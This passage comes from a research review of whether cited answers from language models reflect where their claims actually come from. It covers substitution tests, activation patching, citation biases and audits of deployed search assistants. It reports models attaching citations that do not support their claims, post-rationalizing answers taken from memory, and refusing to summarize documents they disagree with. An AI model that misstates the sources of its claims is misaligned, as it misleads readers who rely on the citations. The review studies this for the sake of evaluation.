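Before the correction, four of the five rates were between 12% and 19%, which Abbas and colleagues had taken as a sign that the effect was stable across datasets. The correction removes exact copies of the number but can leave other clues. A passage about the 2016 Olympics may still name the host city or the champions, which could help a model recall or work out the year. The Washington Monument similarly revealed the original answer in Xie and colleagues' example.

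#### Do people agree with the labels?

After the correction, three graduate students who were not authors of the study each judged 120 answers by Qwen2.5-14B, half of which the test had attributed to memory. They saw the question, the passages and the answer, but not the automatic label or which number the program had changed. Each student agreed with the automatic labels in 77% to 82% of cases, and their majority verdict agreed in 82.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for the majority verdict. The students agreed with each other slightly less often, in 75% to 81% of cases.

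In 18 of the 20 cases where most students disagreed with the test's label, the test attributed the claim to the passages and the students attributed it to memory. In fifteen of those answers, the model followed the edited passage but also objected to it. A choice between passages and memory doesn't fit such answers well, since the model used both.

### Answers that report both numbers

Qwen2.5-14B produced 140 answers that gave both the number in the passages and the number the model had memorized, and added that the source appeared to be wrong. Qwen2.5-7B produced one such answer, Llama-3.1-8B five and the smaller Qwen models none.

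Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because the answers assert the edited number. This choice matters a great deal for Qwen2.5-14B, since the 140 answers make up a third of the 420 claims used to calculate its rate. Its share of claims from memory is 13.3% under that rule, 20.0% if the objecting answers are left out, and 46.7% if they are counted as memory, which would be closer to how the students saw them.

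These may be the best replies in the experiment for a reader, though. The citation correctly reports what the passage contains, and the objection shows that the passage conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. Pham Van and Tran's system does something close to this for *The Double Helix*, but Qwen2.5-14B did it without a specialized system or an instruction to look for conflicts.

Four-fifths of Qwen2.5-14B's objections concerned an ordinary year that contradicted the model's memory, rather than an impossible date. The model objected 43 times when the dates moved by two to five years, 140 times at the default setting and 193 times when they moved by more than a century. It is less certain that the behaviour starts at a particular model size. The researchers wrote their list of objecting phrases after reading this model's answers, so it may have missed phrases that other models use to object.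 But a check that didn't use the list also found a difference. Among the answers that the test's basic rule could not decide, 58% of Qwen2.5-14B's contained both numbers, against 16% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

### Why 57%, 14% and 8% measure different things

It is tempting to read the three best-known figures as successive estimates of how often models post-rationalize, with the newer studies correcting the older one downward. But they count different events:

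| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan | Abbas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 57% | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| Model | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Change to the passages | Cited statement added to a relevant, uncited passage | Four words added to a retrieved, uncited passage | Number replaced in every passage |
| Event counted | Model cites the altered passage for the statement | Matching sentence cites the altered passage | Model repeats the original number |
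| Out of | 476 answers that repeated the statement | 371 cited sentences | 426 claims that gave one of the two numbers |

The 57% and 14% figures are the most comparable, since both come from planted-phrase tests on Natural Questions. Counting the answers that Wallat and colleagues discarded lowers their 57% to 39%, which narrows the gap. The citation format probably explains some of the remaining difference, because Command R+ could add a third document to two good ones, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had to give up its original citation. The copied words also differed, since Command R+'s statements were often complete names, such as "Carl Weathers", while Khan and Bhuyan's rule could produce a fragment. The studies also used different models, so it isn't possible to tell how much each factor contributed.

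The 14% and the 8.2% come from the same model but concern different parts of its behaviour. A planted phrase tests how the model chooses a citation. The citation's move to the Batman cartoon showed that matching words could outweigh a passage's support for the claim. Post-rationalization in the full sense requires the model to have the answer before it uses the passages. Khan and Bhuyan write that the model "knew the answer", but their test doesn't establish this. Ledger's name was in the context both times, so the model could equally have taken it from there and then cited the wrong passage.

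The substitution test, by contrast, helps show whether a claim came from the passages, but it is a poor check on whether the model cites the right one. If a model repeats 1977 when every passage has been edited to say 1952, it has not copied the date from the passages, although other details in them may have helped it remember. But suppose two passages contain the same date, and the model takes it from one and cites the other. After the edit, both contain the false date, the model reports it, and the claim counts as coming from the passages even though the model cited the wrong one.

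A model can therefore fail one test and pass the other. It may read an answer correctly and then cite any passage with matching words, or it may answer from memory and consistently cite the one article that supports the answer. Neither study ran both tests on the same claims, so how often the two faults occur together is unknown from these results.

#### When the passage and the memory agree

Readers most often see citations where the model's memory and the cited passage agree, and neither test observes this case directly. The substitution test has to make the two disagree, so its result shows which source the model follows when they conflict. The model may use a different source when they agree.

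For the 29 known facts that Qwen2.5-7B kept, the model may have answered from memory with both the original and the edited passage, or it may have read the original date in the passage and turned to memory only when the edited date conflicted with it. For the 191 facts on which it followed the edited passages, it may have used the original passages too, or it may have relied on memory until a passage contradicted it. The 8.2% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on how often the model answers from memory in ordinary use.

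The edit also makes the citations on claims from memory incorrect, because the cited passages no longer contain the number. A reader who opened one would notice. When the passages are unedited, the same model plausibly also gives citations that are correct but unfaithful, but this is an inference.

### What is known about larger models

The largest model in any of these experiments is Command R+, with 104 billion parameters, and the largest in the substitution test has 14 billion. If the trend in the Qwen family holds for frontier models, the most capable ones available, they would keep their remembered answers more often than smaller ones. But the trend in objections suggests that they would also disclose more conflicts. The evidence on frontier models comes from studies with other aims.

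Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents and asked models to summarise them. The documents in each pair were identical except for the central claim, which was true in one and false or objectionable in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim as written, or with a clearly separate disclaimer, for 99% of the documents it agreed with and 67% of those it did not.

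Models differed most in how they departed from a document. On documents containing social bias or misinformation about health and science, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to write a summary in 47% of cases and silently reversed the claim in 1%. One version of the openly available Tulu-3 70B silently reversed it in 47% of cases, and Gemma-3 27B added an open disclaimer in 24%. These models were asked to report a source and wrote no citations, so the rates do not carry over to cited answers. Still, a substitution test on such models would count a silent reversal as an answer from memory and discard a refusal, so two models that reject the same passages equally often could get very different scores.

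Other studies compare the finished answer with the retrieved text. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled runs. Upwards of 15% to 20% of the claims in their answers had no support in any page the search returned. The researchers suggest that these claims may come from memory, but they could also arise when a model misreads a page or draws its own conclusion from several. A claim that a page does support may still have come from memory, so the figure is not an estimate of how often models answer from memory.

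The same problem affects *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a contest on answering scientific questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave highly relevant answers but scored poorly on an automatic measure of how well the supplied passages supported them. The entry concludes that the models answered mostly from what they had learned in training. The low support scores fit that explanation, but testing it would require changing the passages to see whether the answers change.

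Researchers can run the substitution test on closed models, because they only need to edit the passages and read the second answer. Abbas and colleagues say that they left out closed models because their method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which those models do not expose. That requirement applies to their attempts to detect claims from memory without editing the passages. Selvam and Ghosh have already shown with GPT-5.4 that researchers can save a model's own searches, change one element and have the model answer again. Consumer products are harder to test, because outside researchers can't edit the pages that ChatGPT or Gemini retrieves before the model reads them.

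## What makes a model pick one passage to cite

Editing the passages can show that a citation is unfaithful, but not how the model produced it. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also change the values it computes while processing the text, without editing the passages. Van Dort and Heuss did this with Llama-3.1-8B to find out what makes it add a citation.

### Swapping values between two runs

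A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another to see which of them affect the output. Van Dort and Heuss used it on short factual questions:

1. They asked, for example, for the capital of Uganda and supplied a document stating that it is Kampala. The model tended to follow its answer with a citation.
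2. They asked the same question with an irrelevant document, a sentence of the same form about something else. The model then tended to end its sentence without a citation, as the prompt instructed.
3. They repeated one run, replaced the activations at one place with those from the other run, and measured how far the model moved towards citing or not citing.

The measure compares two possible next tokens, the bracket that opens a citation and the full stop that ends the sentence. The model gives each a logit, a raw score that it later converts into a probability. If d is the bracket's logit minus the full stop's, then:

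score = (d patched − d irrelevant) / (d relevant − d irrelevant)

A score of 0 means the model's tendency to cite is the same as with the irrelevant document, and 1 means it is the same as with the relevant one. As an invented example, if d is −2 with the irrelevant document and 4 with the relevant one, a swap that raises d from −2 to 1 scores 0.5.

The process begins in the first layer, where the model enriches its representation of "Uganda" in the document. Information about it then reaches the same name in the question. Swapping the activations at "Uganda" in the question between the two runs was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording was identical in both. Van Dort and Heuss infer that these activations indicate that the name also appears in the document.

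Between layers 10 and 20 of the model's 32, many parts each contribute a little to the tendency to cite. Disrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, removed more than 60% of that tendency. Restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%, so citing seems to require several conditions at once. In the later layers, the signals combine at the end of the answer and influence whether the model writes a citation bracket or a full stop.

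Matching names is a sensible shortcut in this experiment because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the model also checks that a document contains the answer. A document about Uganda's currency would be a harder test, since it would contain the right name but not the answer.

The substitution test offers some evidence on that point. Abbas and colleagues traced 70 claims to the same model's memory, and the model attached a citation to 66 of them. The edited passages were about the right subject but no longer agreed with the claim. Name matching would produce this result, although the model had no agreeing passage to cite instead.

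### Does citing run in parallel to answering?

Van Dort and Heuss found that the activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences on the citation. Those activations should have been among them if the citation depended on the model using the document to form its answer. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a separate process, based on cues such as matching names, can produce the citation while the model works out its answer.

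This is suggestive, but they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not measure how much that process overlaps with citing. The signals for citing also come together at the answer's position, so the two processes may be connected.

They next strengthened or weakened the parts they had found by multiplying the parts' outputs. Multiplying by 1.2 restored over 90% of the document citations the model should have made but had not, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. Multiplying the outputs of a stricter selection of parts by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations, but slightly reduced the number of correct answers.

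Across the full set of questions, though, strengthening the parts produced more correct citations when the documents were relevant and slightly more spurious ones when they were irrelevant. Weakening the parts reduced both. The parts therefore seem to control how readily the model cites more than how well it tells good sources from bad ones.

The same adjustment had some effect on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Without retuning, multiplying by 1.2 raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to 2.4% across 6,808 questions. The model still failed this strict test almost every time, though some failures were only a matter of format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a citation marker.

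The share of correct answers on HotpotQA also rose, from 55% to 64%. If the adjusted parts affected only citations, the answers should not have improved, so at least some of these parts probably also help the model use documents, which is evidence against a complete separation between citing and answering.

All these results come from one fairly small model. Activation patching shows which parts matter but not the paths between them, so the account of information passing from one stage to the next is partly a hypothesis. Because the measure is the model's preference for a bracket over a full stop, a part that appears to promote citing may only delay the end of the sentence. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) also cautions that an intervention can change what a model does without showing that the unedited model relies on the same mechanism.

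### The document's language

When several documents are available, the model must also choose which one to cite. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a document's language affects that choice when its content stays the same. They had OpenAI's o3 write cited reports from English documents and kept 792 sentences whose citations passed two automatic checks. They then gave six other models each sentence up to the citation number and recorded whether the model's most likely next token was the correct number. They repeated the test with only the cited document translated and the others left in English.

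| Model | English | French | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.4% | 62.9% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 62.6% | 48.4% | 41.3% | 30.4% |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0% | 48.5% | 27.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 65.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9% | 77.4% | 68.8% | 67.3% |

Every model cited the right document most often when it was in English. The drop for other languages was statistically significant in every case except French in Llama-3.1 8B. In a second test on 231 questions, each with one relevant and one irrelevant document, accuracy fell when the relevant document was translated and rose when the irrelevant one was, so relevance did not fully override the effect of language.

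Ki and colleagues call this a language preference, but a model that reads Swahili poorly may fail to recognize that the Swahili document supports the sentence. When they also translated the questions and sentences, models did best in 28 of 48 combinations of model and language if the cited document was in the same language as the question and the others were in English. Shared wording could explain that result, because a French sentence has more words in common with a French document. Poor comprehension can't easily explain it, since the models presumably read English best. In the planted-phrase test, matching words could also attract a citation.

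They also examined at which layer the model chooses a citation, by converting each layer's activations into the token they would predict. In Llama-3.1 8B, citation numbers began to appear around layers 18 to 20 and peaked at layer 22. After that, the model rarely corrected a wrong choice. This fits the late stage that van Dort and Heuss found in the same model, although they studied whether it cites at all, not which document it picks.

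### Labels for human and AI authors

The apparent author of a document may also influence whether a model cites it. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) gave three models ten retrieved documents per question, one of which contained the answer. In one comparison, all the documents were human-written and only the labels changed. The researchers labelled the relevant document as AI-written and the rest as human-written, or the reverse. The table gives the results on 500 questions from Natural Questions, first with the AI label on the relevant document, then with the human label.

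| Model | Cited the relevant document | Share of cited documents that were relevant | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71.8% → 77.2% | 44.8% → 52.3% | 77.2% → 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% → 77.6% | 45.7% → 57.4% | 78.4% → 80.8% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% → 74.0% | 65.8% → 69.1% | 79.4% → 78.4% |

All three models cited the relevant document more often when it was labelled as human-written. They did so even when a model had rewritten all the documents, so the preference does not depend on the style of human writing. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* found that models favour generated passages, but it did not label authorship. The two findings are compatible because a model can favour the style of generated text and still cite a document less often when it is labelled as AI-written.

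The labels changed the models' citations more than their answers. GPT-4 cited the relevant document more often with the human label but gave slightly fewer correct answers. This fits the idea that citing is partly separate from answering, though a model that already knew the answer could also change its citation without changing its answer. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may respond to such labels differently.

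### News outlets and familiar names

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, examined the names of news outlets. They collected 1,340 pairs of articles from 2024, with each pair covering the same event from a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet. Five models answered a question about each event from its two articles, in both orders. The score was:

citation preference index = 100 × (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

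The scores ranged from 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6 for Qwen2.5-14B. Even the highest score is a moderate lean, equivalent to about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones.

Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the models' lean towards left-leaning outlets, and swapping the names between articles shifted citations towards whichever article now had the left-leaning outlet's name. GPT-4o could identify an outlet's leaning from its name 99.8% of the time, but from an article's text only 63.6%. The models therefore seem to have responded mainly to what they knew about the outlets. The outlets' politics may not be the reason, since outlets also differ in fame and reputation for accuracy. Telling the models to keep their answers and citations unbiased usually made the lean stronger.

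Some reliance on a source's identity is reasonable, because a reliable source gives stronger evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether models rely on it, using invented facts from invented sources so that the models could have no memory of either. When two claims conflicted, 11 of 13 models favoured claims from government bodies and newspapers over claims from private individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. The study recorded which claim the model chose, not which source it cited.

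Familiarity with a name also seems to matter in commercial search. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked the model behind one version of ChatGPT to recommend websites without searching. When it did search, the websites it had recommended had 1.6 times the odds of being cited as others at the same rank in its results. This is a correlation, and the familiar websites may also have had better pages.

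In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) removed that difference by changing only the names on a product page. On average, four models ranked the page 0.44 places higher out of five with its real brand and product names than with invented ones. Rewriting the text without changing its facts had almost no effect.

Information about the user can have a larger effect. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) had six models answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results. A saved note that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points.

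### Agreement with memory or outward features?

These experiments changed a document's language, label or outlet but kept its content the same. Its agreement with the model's memory therefore didn't change, so agreement can't explain the change in citations. The experiments show that these outward features affect citation, but they don't measure the effect of agreement, because none of them varied agreement while keeping the outward features the same.

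Factors unrelated to a model's memory can also determine which passage it cites. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models pairs of product reviews with invented brand and publisher names. The review they cited first was usually the one that was on topic, listed first, more recent or the only one to state a price. Including the question's key terms also raised a review's odds of being cited first, by an estimated factor of 6 to 40. Formatting had little effect.

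Outward features are a weaker explanation for citations that consistently favour one side of a question. A human label or the first position in a list can be given as easily to a document that contradicts the model as to one that agrees with it. If these features were spread evenly across documents, they would make citations erratic. They can produce a consistent bias only if they go together with particular claims. This could happen if a model tends to cite well-known English-language outlets and also learned its claims from them.

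A passage's agreement with a model's memory can affect citation indirectly, by influencing the answer. Xie and colleagues found that a single document that agrees with a model's memory can make the model much more likely to keep its remembered answer. Once the model has written that answer, a passage containing it is the obvious one to cite. Memory may then help determine the answer, while outward features may help determine which of several supporting passages the model cites.

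### An experiment to separate them

An experiment could assign memories at random. Researchers would train two copies of an open model on conflicting invented facts, so that one copy learns Ames designed a certain bridge and the other learns Brandt did. Both copies would then receive the same two passages, one naming each designer. The researchers would also swap the passages' outlets and their order, much as *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) crosses the displayed source with the order of two search results.

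If agreement with memory matters, the two copies will cite different passages even though they read identical text. If the outlet matters, both copies will change their citations when the outlet names are swapped. Both effects would be measured in percentage points on the same questions, so they would be comparable.

In that comparison, the model would still choose both the answer and the citation. To separate the two choices, the researchers could supply a finished sentence and ask only for the citation number, as Ki and colleagues did. Suppose the sentence gives the bridge's opening year as 1931, and both passages confirm that year but name different designers. Either passage would be a correct citation. If a copy prefers the passage naming the designer it remembers, it must be influenced by the match with its memory, because the sentence does not mention a designer.

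Selvam and Ghosh have already carried out part of this design with real web pages. They found 113 pairs of documents in which both members appeared to support the same fact, then changed their order or layout and had GPT-5.4 write the answer again. The citation rate was 42 percentage points higher for documents ranked first in the original searches than for those ranked fifth. But swapping the two documents in a pair changed the rate by only 7.9 points, and did not change it at all in a follow-up test. Most of the apparent advantage of a high rank therefore came from other differences between the documents, and a study that only observed citations could overstate the effect of memory in the same way.

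The bridge experiment would need repeated runs to allow for chance variation in citations. A model may also use facts added by brief training differently from facts it has seen thousands of times. If the two copies differed in what they cited only when they wrote their own answers, and not when they completed the citation for a supplied sentence, a developer who wanted less selective citation would have to change how the model reaches its answer.

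## What citation scores measure and why they miss the origin of a claim

Van Dort and Heuss had to look inside a model to study how it cites, whereas most evaluations of cited answers use only the finished text. They check whether each cited passage supports its statement, which a person or an entailment model can do without access to the system.

### Scoring support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used definition of support. A statement is attributable to identified sources if the system supplies source passages and an ordinary reader would agree that the statement holds "according to" them. In one example, a system says that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. The source gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) but not his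 age. A reader can work out his age from these dates, so the statement is attributable. The definition does not require the source to be reliable or the statement to be true. Rashkin and colleagues leave both to other measures.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this idea into automatic scores for the ALCE benchmark. They treat each sentence of an answer as a statement and use an entailment model to judge support. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the model judges that the passages P support the statement s, and 0 otherwise. The two scores are:

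- **Citation recall:** the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A statement without a citation scores 0.
- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that belong to a supported statement and are not irrelevant. A citation c, one of the set C attached to s, is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, the passage does not support the statement alone, and the other passages support it without that one.

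To see how the scores work, suppose an answer about Harrison has three sentences and draws on three passages. Passage 1 gives his date of birth and the name and release date of his first solo album. Passage 2 describes the Beatles' trip to India, and passage 3 explains that the album was a film soundtrack.

| Statement | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 for passage 1, 0 for passage 2 |
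| Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and it was a film soundtrack. | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 for each |
| *Wonderwall Music* was the first solo album by a Beatle. | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%, and precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. In the first sentence, passage 2 is irrelevant because passage 1 is enough. The second sentence needs both passages for full support, so both citations count. The third sentence may well be true, but it scores zero because passage 2 contains nothing about it.

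A poor answer can still get high citation scores. Gao and colleagues found that a system could score almost perfectly on citations by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness.

### Audits of deployed systems

In March and April 2026, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini compare 761,495 citations with them on a five-level scale:

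1. Fabricated: the page supports none of the claims.
2. Misattributed: the page offers only tangential evidence.
3. Contradicted: the answer reverses the page's claim or drops its hedging.
4. Amplified: the answer omits an important qualification.
5. Supported: the page supports every claim.

The lowest two levels counted as failures and made up 30.6% of citations. The lowest level, fabricated, accounted for 24.5% of all citations. The threshold is lenient in that an answer can reverse what the page says and still pass.

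Failure rates ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9%, with GPT-5 at 42.3%. Some of the gap between providers may come from how the researchers extracted the cited part of each answer. Anthropic's and Google's interfaces return it directly. For the other three providers, the researchers took two sentences around each citation marker, which could include a claim the citation was not meant to cover. But the extraction method can't explain all the variation, because Perplexity's two models had failure rates of 18.0% and 34.1% under the same method.

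Even when few of a model's citations fail, most of its answers can contain a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 13.1% of its citations, but it gave almost 13 per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure. A source can also support a claim and still be a poor choice. Seo and colleagues rated 30.1% of Claude Haiku's citations and 8.0% of GPT-5's as unsuitable types of source for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question.

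In an earlier audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had human judges assess Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The two audits used different questions, judges and definitions, so comparing them doesn't show whether citations have improved since.

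AI answers can become more accurate while their citations support them less often. The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, in late 2025 and again in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

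In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements they could check in Google's AI overviews were supported (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher on physician-written criteria for accuracy and completeness, although support and scores had a weak positive relationship on short questions alone. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

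Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on its memory than on the pages, that it may write an answer first and then find citations to fit it, or that the pages may be out of date. They say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

When a cited page does not support a claim, the model may have taken the claim from a page it read but did not cite, rather than from memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that between 14% and 53% of the claims made by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had support only in search results that the answer did not cite.

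### Why support does not reveal origin

A supported citation doesn't show whether the model took the claim from the document or from memory. ALCE's scores depend only on the statement and the cited passages. In Wallat and colleagues' Berlin example, these are the same whether the model copied the answer from document 1 or remembered it, so the scores are the same too. Even a perfect entailment model or a careful human judge couldn't distinguish the two cases from the same text.

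Across many answers, though, whether a citation supports a statement could be a statistical clue to where the statement came from. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ASQA questions without any passages, then attached to each sentence the closest match among 100 retrieved passages. None of those passages could have influenced the answer, yet citation recall was 26.7%. When ChatGPT read five passages and cited them as it wrote, recall was 73.6%. The answers were almost equally correct, at 38.3% without passages and 40.4% with them. If a reader knew that half of a set of statements came from each method, a missing or unsupportive citation would be a fair reason to suspect that a statement came from the model's memory.

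That clue depends on citations being poor when they are added after the answer is written. Gao and colleagues matched passages to sentences by similarity, without checking whether the passage supported the sentence. A system that searched more thoroughly for supporting passages would have higher citation recall, even though its answers still came entirely from memory. Selection can also raise recall for answers written from passages. When the researchers generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, the average rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, although the model wrote each answer the same way as before. Citation scores therefore become weaker evidence of where a system's claims came from as the system gets better at finding or selecting agreement.

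### Ten ways to look for memory

Abbas and colleagues tested whether ten other methods could identify claims from memory. They used each method to score claims that their substitution test had labelled as coming from memory or from the passages. They report each method's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

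Several of the methods remove passages and observe what happens to the claim's probability. Leave-one-out removes them one at a time:

contribution of passage j = log p(claim | all passages) − log p(claim | all passages except j)

If removing any single passage makes little difference, the claim may have come from memory. But the same result can occur when two passages contain the same fact, because the model can use either one when the other is missing.

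*ContextCite* (2024) reduces this problem by removing passages in random combinations. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the steps:

1. Choose at random which passages to keep.
2. Measure the probability p that the model gives to its original response with only those passages.
3. Repeat this many times, then fit a linear model to the results: logit p ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ. Here vⱼ is 1 if passage j was kept and 0 if it was not.
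4. Take the weight wⱼ as passage j's contribution.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains two of the choices. The logit can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability limited to between 0 and 1. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which is appropriate because a response usually depends on only a few sources. This lets the method work with fewer trials than there are sources.

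Suppose two passages give the same date, and the logit of the model's answer is 3 if at least one is present and −1 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each passage a contribution of zero. Under ContextCite, keeping passage 1 makes no difference when passage 2 is present, but raises the logit by 4 when passage 2 is missing. With each case equally likely, each passage gets a weight of about 2 before LASSO shrinks it.

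Other methods compare the model's predictions with and without all the passages. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If P is the model's prediction for the next word with the passages, Q is its prediction without them, and M is their average, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M) over possible next words, weighted by P. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 bit when they share no words. Suppose the model gives "1977" a probability of 95% with the passages. Treating all other words as a single alternative, the divergence is about 0.04 bits if the model gave "1977" 80% without the passages, and about 0.62 bits if it gave only 10%. The low value suggests that the answer came from memory, because the passages barely changed the prediction.

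The table gives each method's average AUROC across the six models that Abbas and colleagues tested. The disputed word is the number that the substitution test changed.

| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Change in the predictions at the disputed word when the passages are added | 0.789 |
| Localised contrast | Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed word | 0.788 |
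| ConSens | How predictable the text is with and without the passages | 0.699 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the cited passage alone keeps the claim likely | 0.674 |
| Sentence-level contrast | Change in the probability of the whole sentence | 0.669 |
| Leave-one-out, sum | Total effect of removing each passage in turn | 0.615 |
| Leave-one-out, maximum | Largest effect of removing any one passage | 0.613 |
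| Necessity | Whether removing the cited passage makes the claim less likely | 0.594 |
| Entailment | Whether any passage supports the claim | 0.514 |
| TrustMargin | Relative plausibility of the remembered and retrieved answers | 0.462 |

Measuring at the disputed word works best because only one of the dozen or so tokens in a sentence carries the disputed value, so averaging over the sentence dilutes the signal. However, the localised contrast was clearly better than the sentence-level one, in statistical terms, on only three of the six models.

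Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite only on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random combinations per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507, compared with 0.541 for leave-one-out on the same claims, so accounting for duplicated facts did not help here. They suggest that removing a passage weakens the support for every possible answer without forcing the model to choose between them. ContextCite is also meant to estimate how much a passage contributes to a claim's probability, not whether the claim came from that passage.

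### What the entailment result shows

Abbas and colleagues say that entailment fails because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it remembers. This is sound for ordinary citations, but it can't explain the 0.51 in their experiment, because they had edited the passages to contradict the remembered claims.

The cited passage contained the claimed number for 96.5% of the cited claims that Qwen2.5-7B took from the passages, but for none of its 35 claims from memory. Searching the cited passage for the number would therefore have separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.98, while the entailment model scored 0.532 on the same passages. The entailment model also gave the claims from memory a higher average support score (0.329) than the claims from the passages (0.214).

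The entailment model therefore missed a plain contradiction in the text. It may have given too much weight to the many words the claim and passage still shared, and too little to the one number that differed. Abbas and colleagues tried three more entailment models, and the average across all four and the six language models was 0.532. These results are good evidence that such models are poor at detecting a changed number, at least in passages like these, but not that support and origin are unrelated when the passages are unaltered.

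A better entailment model would be worth having because it would catch the mismatched dates in the Seljuk Empire example, which would mislead a reader who relied on the citation. But it would still accept a date that the answering model produced from memory if the cited passage happened to confirm it.

Abbas and colleagues could test their explanation more directly by keeping the labels from the substitution test but scoring the original answers against the original passages. If the citations supported both groups of claims equally well, even a perfect entailment model would score close to 0.5. The number search would fail too, because the original passages contain the number for both groups of claims.

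### Knowing an answer and using it

The best detectors largely measure whether the model knew the answer, but a model can know an answer without using that knowledge.

The clearest evidence is that the detector performs about as well without the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model's uncertainty at the disputed word gave an AUROC of 0.778 without any passages, and the change in that uncertainty when the passages were added gave 0.776. A score computed before the model receives a passage can't show whether the model later used it. Measurements taken only with the passages present were no better than chance on five of the six models. Once an answer is in the prompt, the model is confident about it whether or not it could also recall that answer from training.

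Whether a model knows a fact is still a useful clue to the source of its answer, because it can't remember what it never learned. But Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages on most of the facts it knew, and the detector is poor at distinguishing those cases from ones where the model answered from memory. The detector's AUROC was 0.812 on facts the model did not know and 0.651 on facts it did.

Ordinary searches are even harder, because the passages usually agree with what the model learned in training. The model's predictions are then nearly the same with and without the passages, so the detector would mark a claim as suspicious even if the model had copied it from a passage.

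The 0.79 also applies only when the detector knows which word to examine. In practice it would have to check every candidate. When Abbas and colleagues scored all the suitable numbers in each of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and took the most suspicious, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. The disputed number ranked as most suspicious in 51.3% of answers, about twice the rate expected by chance. The researchers searched only numbers, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find a remembered name or explanation.

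### When a warning is worth giving

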